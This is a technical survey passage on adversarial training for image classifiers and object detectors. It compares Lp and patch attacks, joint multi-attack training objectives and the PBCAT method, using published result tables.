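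*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) varied the perturbation bound used in training and tested on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, none of them a patch. A standard network was about 74.5% accurate on the corrupted pictures. L∞ training at 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while training at the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. Larger bounds lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and accuracy on corrupted pictures fell with it.

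L2 training with a well-chosen radius reached 83.4%. On ImageNet-100, the gain was much smaller, from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Results from Kaufmann and colleagues fit this pattern. Their ResNet-50s trained with large Lp bounds did worse than the standard network on common corruptions. They also did worse on unoptimized versions of the researchers' own eight attacks, with accuracy of 43.2% after L2 training and 40.6% after L∞ training, compared with 55.2% after standard training. Lp training helped only when an attacker optimized the changes. Strong Lp training therefore seems to protect more against an attacker's optimization than against the distortion itself, much as it gives a small advantage against optimized patches but not against random ones.

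### Overlap or lower sensitivity?

Protection against one attack might carry over to another because the two can make many of the same changes, so training on one includes examples of the other. Alternatively, adversarial training might make a model less sensitive to changes in general.

Perceptual training does well because its attack overlaps with other attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared the images on which each attack succeeded, their perceptual attack succeeded on nearly all those vulnerable to L2 changes or warping. Overlap may also explain the JPEG results. The transform behind JPEG roughly preserves the Euclidean length of a change but not its largest value at any pixel, so JPEG attacks should have more in common with L2 attacks than with L∞ attacks. The patch results also fit this explanation, since the usual Lp bounds exclude almost every full-strength patch.

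But the table of L∞ bounds contradicts any simple version of this explanation. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so raising the bound cannot reduce the overlap with any other attack, yet protection against the six test attacks fell. Protection probably depends on the changes that training actually produces, and an attack with a large bound may seldom produce the smaller or differently shaped changes that the bound allows.

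Overlap also doesn't easily explain why training at 1/255 helped against common corruptions on CIFAR-10, since these corruptions lie far from the clean picture in Lp distance. Lower sensitivity is a more natural explanation. It also fits one of the models tested by Dai and colleagues, which had no adversarial training but was trained with a penalty on strong responses to small random changes. That model ranked among the top six on average and third against the worst attack, although its worst-case score was only 2.47.

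Kireev and colleagues tested the sensitivity explanation more directly with gradient regularization, which penalizes a model when its loss changes quickly around the clean picture. This raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 74.6% to 78.3%, less than half the gain from L2 training. Low sensitivity around the clean picture therefore explains only part of the benefit of L2 training.

Training can also lower a model's loss at one noise strength without lowering it at weaker ones. When Kireev and colleagues added random noise of a fixed strength to every training picture, the model's loss was lowest near that strength and higher for weaker noise. General insensitivity and overlap predict neither this result nor the harm from elastic training. Both effects look more like specialization, in which a model adapts to the changes it is trained on and handles others worse.

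A network's sensitivity to faint changes is a poor guide to its robustness against patches, as the invented network with 16 clipped cells showed. Models like those of Kang and colleagues, who used much larger bounds than usual, could be used to test whether it helps if the changes allowed in training include patches. One of their models had an L2 radius of 37.6, which in a mid-grey picture allows any change inside a square of 43 by 43 pixels. Another had an L1 radius of 2,400, which allows any change inside a square of 40 by 40 pixels in the same picture. Both bounds therefore allowed sizeable patches in training, but Kang and colleagues did not attack the models with any. If such models still failed against patches of that size, it would confirm that allowing a change in training is not enough when the training attack rarely finds it.

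## Training classifiers against several attack types at once

A defender can run a separate attack for each kind of change and train on all the results, instead of widening one bound until it includes patches. The goal is robustness to the union of the attack sets, S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ. The attacker may use any change from any of the sets, and may choose a different kind for each picture. A model's union accuracy is the share of pictures that it classifies correctly under every one of the attacks.

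Union accuracy, the share of pictures a model classifies correctly under every attack, cannot be calculated from its accuracies under the separate attacks. Suppose a model classifies 60% of pictures correctly under an L∞ attack and 60% under a patch attack. If these are the same pictures, its union accuracy is 60%, but if they overlap as little as possible, it is 20%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

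### Three training objectives

Tramèr and Boneh propose two ways to extend the usual min-max problem to n attacks. For a picture x with label y, training minimizes one of these losses:

- Average: (1/n) × the sum over i of [ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- Worst case: max over i of [ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

With one L∞ attack and one patch attack, a training step goes as follows (the losses are invented):

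1. Run PGD on the clean picture within the L∞ bound. The loss reaches 0.4.
2. Start again from the clean picture and run the patch attack. The loss reaches 1.6.
3. Under the average objective, update the weights to lower the mean loss of 1.0, so that both attacked pictures contribute. Under the worst-case objective, discard the L∞ picture and lower the loss of 1.6 on the patched one.

The worst-case objective is closer to union accuracy, which counts an image as wrong if any one attack succeeds. But while the patch attack has the higher loss on an image, the model learns nothing from the L∞ attack on that image.

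Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) merged the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks into one method, multi steepest descent, which compares them at every step instead of at the end. It tries one step of each kind from the current image, keeps the one with the highest loss, and continues from there.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compared the three objectives on CIFAR-10 under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Union accuracy was 43.3% with the average, 46.1% with the worst case and 47.0% with the combined attack. The paper did not test patches, so this ranking covers only Lp attacks.

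Other parts of the training procedure mattered at least as much as the choice of objective. Accuracy fluctuated strongly from one pass through the training data to the next, so Xiao and colleagues averaged the model's weights over the later part of training. This steadied accuracy and raised it by 1.6 to 3.4 points, depending on the method.

### A case in which no model can resist both attacks

A model might fail against a union because training is difficult, or because no model could succeed. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the second can happen. In their data model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

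- The strong feature x₀ equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are random numbers with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

This example uses d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, values chosen here for illustration. Then η is 0.02, and a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the sum of the weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time, because its mean is 200 on the label's side of zero and its standard deviation is 100.

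One attacker has an L∞ bound of 2η, or 0.04, and shifts the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02 or the reverse, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A second attacker has an L1 bound of 2 and uses all of it to flip x₀ between +1 and −1.

| Accuracy in the example | No attack | All weak features shifted | Strong feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses only x₀ | 95% | 95% | 5% |
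| Classifier that adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Each classifier relies on evidence that one attacker cannot change and the other can reverse. The two accuracies under attack add up to 100% in both rows, and the theorem proves that this holds for every classifier, however complicated.

In the proof, when the L∞ attacker shifts an example with label +1, the result has the strong feature of a +1 and the weak features of a −1. When the L1 attacker flips x₀ in an example with label −1, the result has the same strong and weak features. The classifier cannot tell the two results apart, even though their correct labels are opposite.

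Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature matches class +1 and the weak features match class −1, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 when the classes are swapped. Its accuracy is ½(1 + p − q) under the L∞ shift and ½(1 + q − p) under the flip. These accuracies sum to 1 for any p and q, and stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the sum. The average error under the two attacks is therefore at least one half, which is the error of a classifier that always answers +1.

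A second theorem covers L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of the picture. The attacker hides x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

Both results depend on perturbation budgets large enough to reverse or hide one whole kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings in which only a nonlinear model can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. They caution that their data are far simpler than real images.

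### Does the theorem apply to patches?

Tramèr and Boneh's theorems cover Lp and spatial changes, and they do not discuss patches. However, the L1 attack in the first proof changes only one feature, x₀. A patch that covers x₀ can make the same change, so the proof holds unchanged for an L∞ attacker and a patch attacker who can reach x₀.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear classifier that resists every 50-by-50 patch also resists L∞ changes of 4/255. Those patches cover 5% of the picture, while x₀ is one feature out of 10,001. In the example, flipping one weak feature lowers the sum by at most 2, while the L∞ attack lowers it by 400. Resistance to a one-feature patch is therefore weak evidence of resistance to faint changes.

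It is less clear whether real pictures resemble this data model. The conflict between resisting L∞ attacks and resisting patches disappears if the data instead has three strong features, each always equal to the label, and so far apart that a patch can cover only one. The L∞ attacker cannot flip any of the three and the patch attacker can flip only one, so a majority vote among them is always correct under either attack.

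Many objects have several recognizable parts. BagNet's accuracy on ImageNette hardly fell when *PatchGuard* removed its strongest local evidence, which suggests that these pictures contain more evidence than the classifier needs. Two speed-limit signs that differ in one digit are closer to the original model, because a patch over that digit removes the only strong evidence. So the theorem shows that defending against patches can conflict with defending against faint changes, but experiments are needed to measure how severe the conflict is for a given kind of picture.

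### Lp attacks on digits and small photographs

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The bounds on MNIST were 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. On CIFAR-10, they were 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, which is enough for full-contrast changes to five grey pixels. These experiments used only Lp attacks, and each figure comes from 1,000 test images.

| Accuracy, by training | MNIST, L∞ | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, union |
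|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | – | – | – |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst case | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Joint training gives the best union accuracy on both datasets but loses some robustness to each attack. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case model is 5.3 points less accurate than the L∞ specialist under L∞ attacks, and 3.7 points less accurate than the L1 specialist under L1 attacks. If joint training lost no robustness to either attack, union accuracy could reach 66.2%, the lower of the specialists' scores. The model's clean accuracy is 91.2%, between the specialists' 92.0% and 90.8%.

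The union accuracy of 61.1% is also close to the accuracy under the L1 attack alone, so nearly every picture that the model classifies correctly under the L1 attack is also classified correctly under the L∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on their training images. The models may have memorized many of those images because they learned too few features that withstand both attacks.

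The losses on MNIST are much larger, partly because training went wrong. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, with a value of 0. The L∞-trained network learned filters that ignore any value below 0.3, so an L∞ attacker with a bound of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past it. But the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives a gradient-based attack no information about which pixels to raise.

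The L∞-trained network scored 66.9% under a gradient-based L1 attack but 15.0% under one that uses no gradients. The jointly trained networks learned similar filters. Their training loss against L1 and L2 attacks was low because those attacks were failing, and much of their apparent robustness disappeared under stronger tests.

Thresholds could cause the same problem in joint training with patches if the patch attack starts from black pixels, because the attack may have no gradients to follow. A patch that starts from grey or random colours would already be above many thresholds, so it would have gradients. In either case, it is sensible to test the classifier with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

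The standard L1 version of PGD changes one value per step, which is too slow for training. Tramèr and Boneh instead change a share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. When they kept that share constant, the model overfitted to it, so they varied it at random between 0.5% and 20%. Patch training may need similar variety in patch size and shape, though these experiments did not test that.

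### Attackers who mix changes

A union still restricts the attacker to one kind of change per picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who divide their budget, for example by rotating a picture up to half the permitted angle and adding L∞ noise up to half the permitted bound. They applied these attacks to models trained on the worst case:

| Attacks used in training | One kind per picture | Mixed |
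|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two Lp attacks helped the attacker little. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it doesn't help at all against a linear classifier, because splitting the budget between two attacks does an amount of damage between what each would do alone. The proof does not apply to rotation, because rotation moves features around instead of adding to them.

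By the same arithmetic, dividing a budget between noise and the contrast of a patch does not help against a linear classifier. But an attacker who can add both at full strength has no reason to divide the budget. If the earlier linear classifier with evenly spread weights has a margin of 3 on the grey picture, L∞ noise of 4/255 reduces the margin by 1.57 and a 50-by-50 patch reduces it by 2.49, so each fails alone. A full-strength patch with full-strength noise around it reduces the margin by 3.98 and succeeds.

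Robustness to patches and to noise separately does not guarantee robustness to an attack that uses both at once. PBCAT, a training method for object detectors, combines both in the same training image.

### Faint changes and rectangles in one network

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, the source of the earlier video tests in both directions, also trains networks on both the L∞ changes and the rectangles from those tests. The border and scattered-pixel attacks are again used only in testing.

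Its proposed defence, MultiBN, changes the batch normalization layers, which many networks use to rescale their features by a mean and a variance measured during training. Clean clips, clips with faint changes and clips with rectangles produce different feature values, and a shared mean and variance may fit none of them well. MultiBN works as follows:

1. Every normalization layer has three branches, one each for clean clips, L∞ attacks and rectangles. All other weights are shared.
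2. In training, the network learns from all three kinds of clip at once.
3. A second, smaller network examines each incoming clip and estimates which kind it is.
4. The main network combines the outputs of the three branches according to that estimate, so that the most likely branch dominates.

The comparison models are the same network trained with the three older objectives, with clean clips added to each. Union accuracy here is the share of clips that the network classifies correctly both when clean and under each of the four attacks.

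| Accuracy on UCF-101 | Clean | L∞ | Rectangle | Border (unseen) | Scattered pixels (unseen) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Worst case | 72.8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 49.4% | 5.5% |
| Combined attack | 70.2% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 0.7% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

Average training and MultiBN clearly improve on training against a single attack, which gave a union accuracy of 0.3% (L∞) or 7.9% (rectangles). Their results also show that one network can be substantially robust to faint changes and to patches at the same time, which the theorem alone left open.

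Training against both L∞ changes and rectangles reduces accuracy more than combining Lp attacks does on CIFAR-10. Average training is 11 points less accurate under L∞ changes, and 18 under rectangles, than the specialist trained against that attack. For MultiBN, the gaps are 4 and 10 points. On clean images, average training is 20 points less accurate than an undefended classifier and MultiBN is 15 points less accurate, and both are less accurate than either specialist. The datasets and networks differ, so this is only weak evidence that defending against both patches and faint changes is harder than defending against two Lp norms.

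Training with the combined attack gave almost no protection against rectangles, although they were among the training attacks. The results were much like those of a network trained on L∞ changes alone. The L∞ step probably gave the higher loss nearly every time, so the training clips seldom contained a strong rectangle. Multi steepest descent was designed for Lp norms, and comparing single steps may underestimate a patch, which needs many steps to reach full strength.

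The union column partly measures robustness to an attack that was not used in training, the border attack. On a second network, Wide ResNet-50, average training scored 43.1% under L∞ changes and 55.6% under rectangles, but its union accuracy was only 3.5%, entirely because it scored 3.5% under the border attack. MultiBN scored 48.1% against the border on that network, and its union accuracy was 37.8%. On HMDB-51, a harder collection of 51 actions, even MultiBN's union accuracy was just 5.0%.

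### Can an attacker fool the selector?

MultiBN's protection depends on the smaller network choosing the right branch. When the experimenters chose the branch themselves, clean accuracy was 83.7% and union accuracy 40.7%. Automatic selection lowered clean accuracy by nearly ten points and union accuracy by six points.

A wrong choice by the selector can reduce accuracy much more under attack. When rectangles were computed for the same branch that classified them, accuracy was 7.7% for the L∞ branch and 13.5% for the clean branch. An attacker who could make the selector classify a rectangle as a clean clip would defeat most of the defence.

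The paper tested this with an attack that tries to fool both networks together. This attack was weaker than the ordinary one, and it weakened further as more weight was put on fooling the selector. That is not very reassuring, because the attacks ran for only five steps by default, which may be too few to fool both networks. A better test would fix the branch in advance, search only among changes that lead the selector to choose that branch, and run for hundreds of steps.

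MultiBN passed several basic checks. Longer attacks did more damage than single-step ones, and unbounded attacks always succeeded. But such checks can miss a weakness that a tailored attack would find, and nobody has tried very hard to find one, so 34.8% is best read as an upper limit.

The same methods gave a similar picture on CIFAR-10, with L∞ changes of 8/255 and rectangles of 12 by 12 pixels, 14% of the picture:

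| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L∞ | Rectangle | Border (unseen) | Scattered pixels (unseen) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.4% | 47.2% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 67.8% | 28.1% |
| Worst case | 87.7% | 46.3% | 60.0% | 54.6% | 73.6% | 33.7% |
| Combined attack | 93.0% | 52.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 59.6% | 2.2% |
| MultiBN | 94.2% | 49.7% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 36.9% |

On these images, the worst-case objective did better than the average objective, the reverse of the result on video, and MultiBN's lead in union accuracy shrank to about three points. The comparison included no model trained only against L∞ attacks or only against rectangle attacks, so it doesn't show how much joint training reduced robustness to either attack.

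### The cost of computing every attack

Training with the average or worst-case objective requires running every attack on every training image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The average objective also takes more memory, because each update uses all the attacked images. Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size on CIFAR-10 and double the number of training steps.

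Recent work reduces the cost by running one attack per step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice of attack as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. Their method gives each attack a score with three parts:

- how quickly the model's loss under this attack has been falling in recent steps that used it;
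- how the losses under the other attacks changed over periods in which training used this one;
- a bonus for attacks that training has seldom used, so that none drops out for good.

The method then picks the next attack at random, favouring those with high scores. Wang and colleagues used it to fine-tune robust models against 21 attacks: three Lp attacks and 18 others, such as fog, blur and warping. One of the 18 is Prison, which optimizes pixels inside grey bars within a bound, but none is an ordinary patch attack.

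| Fine-tuning method | Average robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average robust accuracy, SVHN (house numbers) | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks at every step, average loss | 51.5% | 56.3% | 47,241 seconds |
| One attack at random | 51.4% | 55.9% | 2,387 seconds |
| One attack chosen by the bandit method | 51.8% | 57.8% | 2,408 seconds |

Training on one attack per step is about twenty times faster and no less accurate. Choosing the attack at random is as fast as using the bandit, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the bandit. The bandit method beats random choice by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and by nearly two points on SVHN. The accuracies are weighted averages over the attacks, with extra weight on Lp attacks for CIFAR-10 and on snow, blur and fog for SVHN. A model can have a good average and still be weak against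 one attack, so these figures do not establish union robustness.

Wang and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. When they fine-tuned a model on one attack after another, for three passes each, it lost more robustness overall than it gained. Training on the later attacks apparently moved the weights too far from values that were robust to the earlier ones. This suggests alternating frequently between patch and Lp attacks instead of finishing one before starting the other, although nobody in this comparison tried that with patches.

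### Telling the network how strong the attack is

The other recurring problem is lower accuracy on clean images, which occurs even when training against a single kind of attack. A model trained at 8/255 is less accurate on clean images than one trained at 1/255, but the model trained at 1/255 fails under stronger perturbations. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) try to avoid this tradeoff with a network that takes the attack bound ε as a second input.

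A small added network turns ε into a scale and a shift for each group of features. This network can adjust the features continuously, whereas MultiBN switches between three sets of normalization values. Each training step draws a bound, computes an attack within it, and passes that bound to the network. The additions increase the number of weights by 4.6%.

On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu compared one such ResNet-18 with ordinary ones trained at a single bound:

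| Accuracy at test bound | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model for each bound | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| New network, told the true bound | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| New network, always told 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
| New network, always told 0 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% |

The network in the second row is robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy only when it is given the attack's bound, which a real defender would not know. A cautious defender would always give it 8/255, which lowers clean accuracy to 87.4%, still above the 84.1% of an ordinary model trained at 8/255. If the defender instead assumed the images were clean, accuracy under the strongest attack would be 11.7%.

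The advantage did not extend to Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. There, a larger network that was given the true bound reached 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for an ordinary model trained at that bound.

Hou and Liu tested their method on images against Lp attacks only, not patches, and on a news text classifier against word replacement. The image experiments also concern an easier kind of union, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a model that resists the largest bound resists them all. Patches and L∞ changes are not nested in this way. A network that adapts to both would need information about the kind of attack as well as its strength, and Hou and Liu leave detecting an unknown attack level to future work.

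## Object detectors: Lp training, patch training and both combined

Object detectors are a natural target for printed patches, because someone who wants to pass a camera unnoticed only needs the detector to miss them. In *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training), Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared detectors trained on faint changes to the whole picture with detectors trained on both faint changes and patches. Their method can put both kinds of change in the same training picture, whereas the joint training methods for classifiers compute the attacks separately.

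### Three detectors and four attacks

The three detectors differ in design. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels them, FCOS predicts boxes and labels in a single stage, and DN-DETR uses a transformer. Each has a backbone, which turns the picture into features, and further layers that turn the features into boxes and labels. Li and colleagues trained them on COCO, a collection of 118,287 training photographs with boxes around objects of 80 kinds. They then ran four attacks on each trained model, with full access to it:

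- PGDPatch puts a small square patch on every object in a COCO picture and optimizes it for that picture with 200 steps of PGD.
- AdvPatch is a printable square patch that hides people. The test uses Inria, a collection of photographs of pedestrians.
- AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for cloth, designed to hide the wearer from many angles.
- AdvCaT is also a pattern for cloth, but it has to look like ordinary camouflage.

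For the two clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure wearing the patterned clothes in front of photographed scenes. They optimized the patterns on 376 scenes and tested them on 130 others. Such clothes cover most of a person, so these attacks fall between a patch and a change to the whole picture.

PGDPatch uses small patches. Li and colleagues say the patches cover 1% to 5% of the object's box, although by their formula a patch covers 4% of a square box and more of a longer one. They give no limit on how far a pixel may change, and 200 steps of size 2 are enough to move a pixel across the whole range from 0 to 255.

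### L∞ training alone

The L∞-trained detectors come from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023), which tested them only against L∞ attacks. *PBCAT* calls this training AdvOD. The table gives AP50, from 0 to 100, for all 80 kinds of object under PGDPatch and for people under the other attacks.

| AP50 under attack | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
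|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, L∞ training | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, standard | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, L∞ training | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, L∞ training | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
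| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

L∞ training improved all three detectors' results against PGDPatch by 9 to 25 points. It also helped Faster R-CNN against the other three attacks. The 30-point gain against AdvTexture is far larger than what L∞ training achieved against patches on video.

These gains are more surprising because L∞ training lowered the detectors' clean scores on COCO. Li, Chen and Hu report a clean AP50 of 62.2 for a standard Faster R-CNN and 49.3 for the L∞-trained one. If these are the models in the table, then under PGDPatch the standard detector kept 30% of its clean score and the L∞-trained one kept 62%. L∞ training barely lowered Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people in the unattacked Inria pictures, which was 96.2 after standard training and 95.9 after L∞ training.

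The L∞-trained Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 under the kind of attack used in its training, an L∞ change of 4/255, so it withstood the small patches about as well as the faint changes. A possible reason comes from the linear classifier with evenly spread weights, which the two attacks damage equally when the patch covers 3.1% of the picture. If a detector judges each object mainly by what lies inside its box, a patch on 4% or 5% of the box is close to that point. Clothing covers far more of the object, but Faster R-CNN still gained a good deal against it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

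After L∞ training, FCOS's score against AdvPatch fell 24 points, from 53.9 to 29.9. A lower clean score is unlikely to be the reason, since L∞ training lowered the clean COCO scores of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by about the same amount (14 and 13 points), yet Faster R-CNN improved against AdvPatch. Perhaps AdvPatch produced a weaker patch for the standard FCOS than for the L∞-trained one. The standard FCOS is certainly not robust to patches in general, since it scored only 17.6 under PGDPatch. Running AdvPatch several times from different starting points would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues report only one score per detector.

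DN-DETR improved from 2.4 to 23.5 against AdvPatch but still failed against adversarial clothing. The only effect of L∞ training common to all three detectors was that it helped against small patches optimized for one picture.

### How much comes from the pretrained backbone?

The L∞-trained detectors differ from the standard ones in two ways, either of which could account for the gains. They were adversarially trained on COCO, and they started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. For Faster R-CNN, this backbone was a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues. One of the robust classifiers in the ImageNet-Patch comparison also came from their work.

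Against L∞ attacks, the backbone matters a great deal. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection with 20 kinds of object, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The rows below use the same optimizer and the same number of passes through the data:

| Backbone before adversarial training on VOC | Backbone's learning rate on VOC | Clean AP50 | AP50 under L∞ attack |
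|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | normal | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary ImageNet and VOC training | normal | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | normal | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 |

In the last row, the backbone was frozen and only the layers after it were trained on the detection pictures. The detector was still far more robust than one whose ordinary backbone was adversarially trained on VOC. Training the ordinary version ten times longer did not make it as robust.

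Li, Chen and Hu suggest that a small disturbance grows as it passes through a network, so robust early layers can stop it before it becomes large. To test this, they adversarially retrained only half of the layers in a ResNet-50 classifier. Accuracy under an L∞ attack was 38.6% when they retrained the early half and 9.9% when they retrained the late half.

None of this involves patches. For those, the best evidence is another L∞-trained Faster R-CNN in *PBCAT*. Its training method, MTD, dates from 2019 and attacks either the label or the position of each box, whichever gives the higher loss. Li and colleagues retrained it without an adversarially pretrained backbone:

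| Faster R-CNN, AP50 for people | No attack (Inria) | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD, ordinary backbone | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD, adversarially pretrained backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

MTD achieved 17 of AdvOD's 19 points of improvement against AdvPatch. On this detector, L∞ training on detection images therefore accounts for most of the protection against an ordinary patch, and the robust backbone adds little. But against AdvTexture, nearly all of the protection disappears without the robust backbone.

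MTD and AdvOD also differ in their training loss, but this probably matters little. When Li, Chen and Hu used the same ordinary backbone with both losses on VOC, the detectors scored 18.2 and 19.0 under L∞ attack. There is no MTD version of FCOS or DN-DETR, so the backbone could still contribute to the drops in score on FCOS. A more direct test would be to put the robust backbone into a detector, train the detector normally, and attack it with patches.

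Li, Chen and Hu also show that a weak attack can make a detector look far more robust than it is. The AARD defense had a published AP50 of 41.5 under L∞ attack, but the original test used a PGD step size equal to the full perturbation bound of 8. When Li, Chen and Hu reduced the step size to 2, AARD's AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of an undefended detector.

### How PBCAT makes a training picture

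Li and colleagues start from the same robust backbone as AdvOD, so it cannot explain PBCAT's lead over AdvOD. For Faster R-CNN, training works as follows:

1. Decide at random, with a probability of one half, whether an object gets a patch. If so, draw a position from a bell curve around the centre of its box and mark out a square there. Its side is 28% of the box's diagonal, which makes it 16% of the area of a square box.
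2. Run the detector on the picture and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Divide the square into 8 by 8 sub-patches and average the size of the gradient in each. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages and leave the rest of the square without a patch.
4. Move the pixel changes in the patch by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit of 64/255.
5. Compute a second change for the whole picture in the same way, with a limit of 4/255, and add the two together.
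6. Use the same run of the network to update the detector's weights, then repeat with the same pictures, eight times in all.

A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 32 to 168 in a selected sub-patch, and from 96 to 104 elsewhere.

The random position matters because, if the patch always lay at the centre of the box, the detector could learn to find objects by looking for patches. Patch training is slow on classifiers because it searches for a good position, and here the gradients replace that search. Free adversarial training, which updates the weights and the attack in the same run, saves more time. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD.

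The combined set of changes includes every L∞ change up to 4/255 and every patch within the patch limit, because either part may be zero. A detector that withstood the whole set would therefore withstand each kind alone. But training produces only some of these changes, mostly ones in which both parts are strong, so PBCAT's robustness to each kind still has to be tested separately.

FCOS and DN-DETR were trained on milder patches than Faster R-CNN, with a perturbation limit of 32/255 and a side of 20% of the box's diagonal, which halved the patch area. This may be one reason PBCAT beat L∞ training by only about one point on these two detectors under PGDPatch, compared with seven on Faster R-CNN.

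### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of the method left out. None of these used global noise alone, but AdvOD is close to such a version. Its training differs in some details, such as using four repeats per batch instead of eight.

| Faster R-CNN, AP50 for people | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
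| Solid square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Global noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Solid patches and global noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches and global noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Global noise is essential. Adding it to patch training more than doubles the score under AdvPatch. Adding solid patches to global noise raises the AdvPatch score by 17 points but lowers the scores against both clothing attacks, halving the one for AdvCaT. Only the full method beats L∞ training by a wide margin against all three attacks.

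Choosing sub-patches by their gradients matters more than splitting up the square patch. A detector trained with a random half of the sub-patches scores 59.0 under AdvPatch, which is lower than with solid patches and barely higher than with L∞ training alone.

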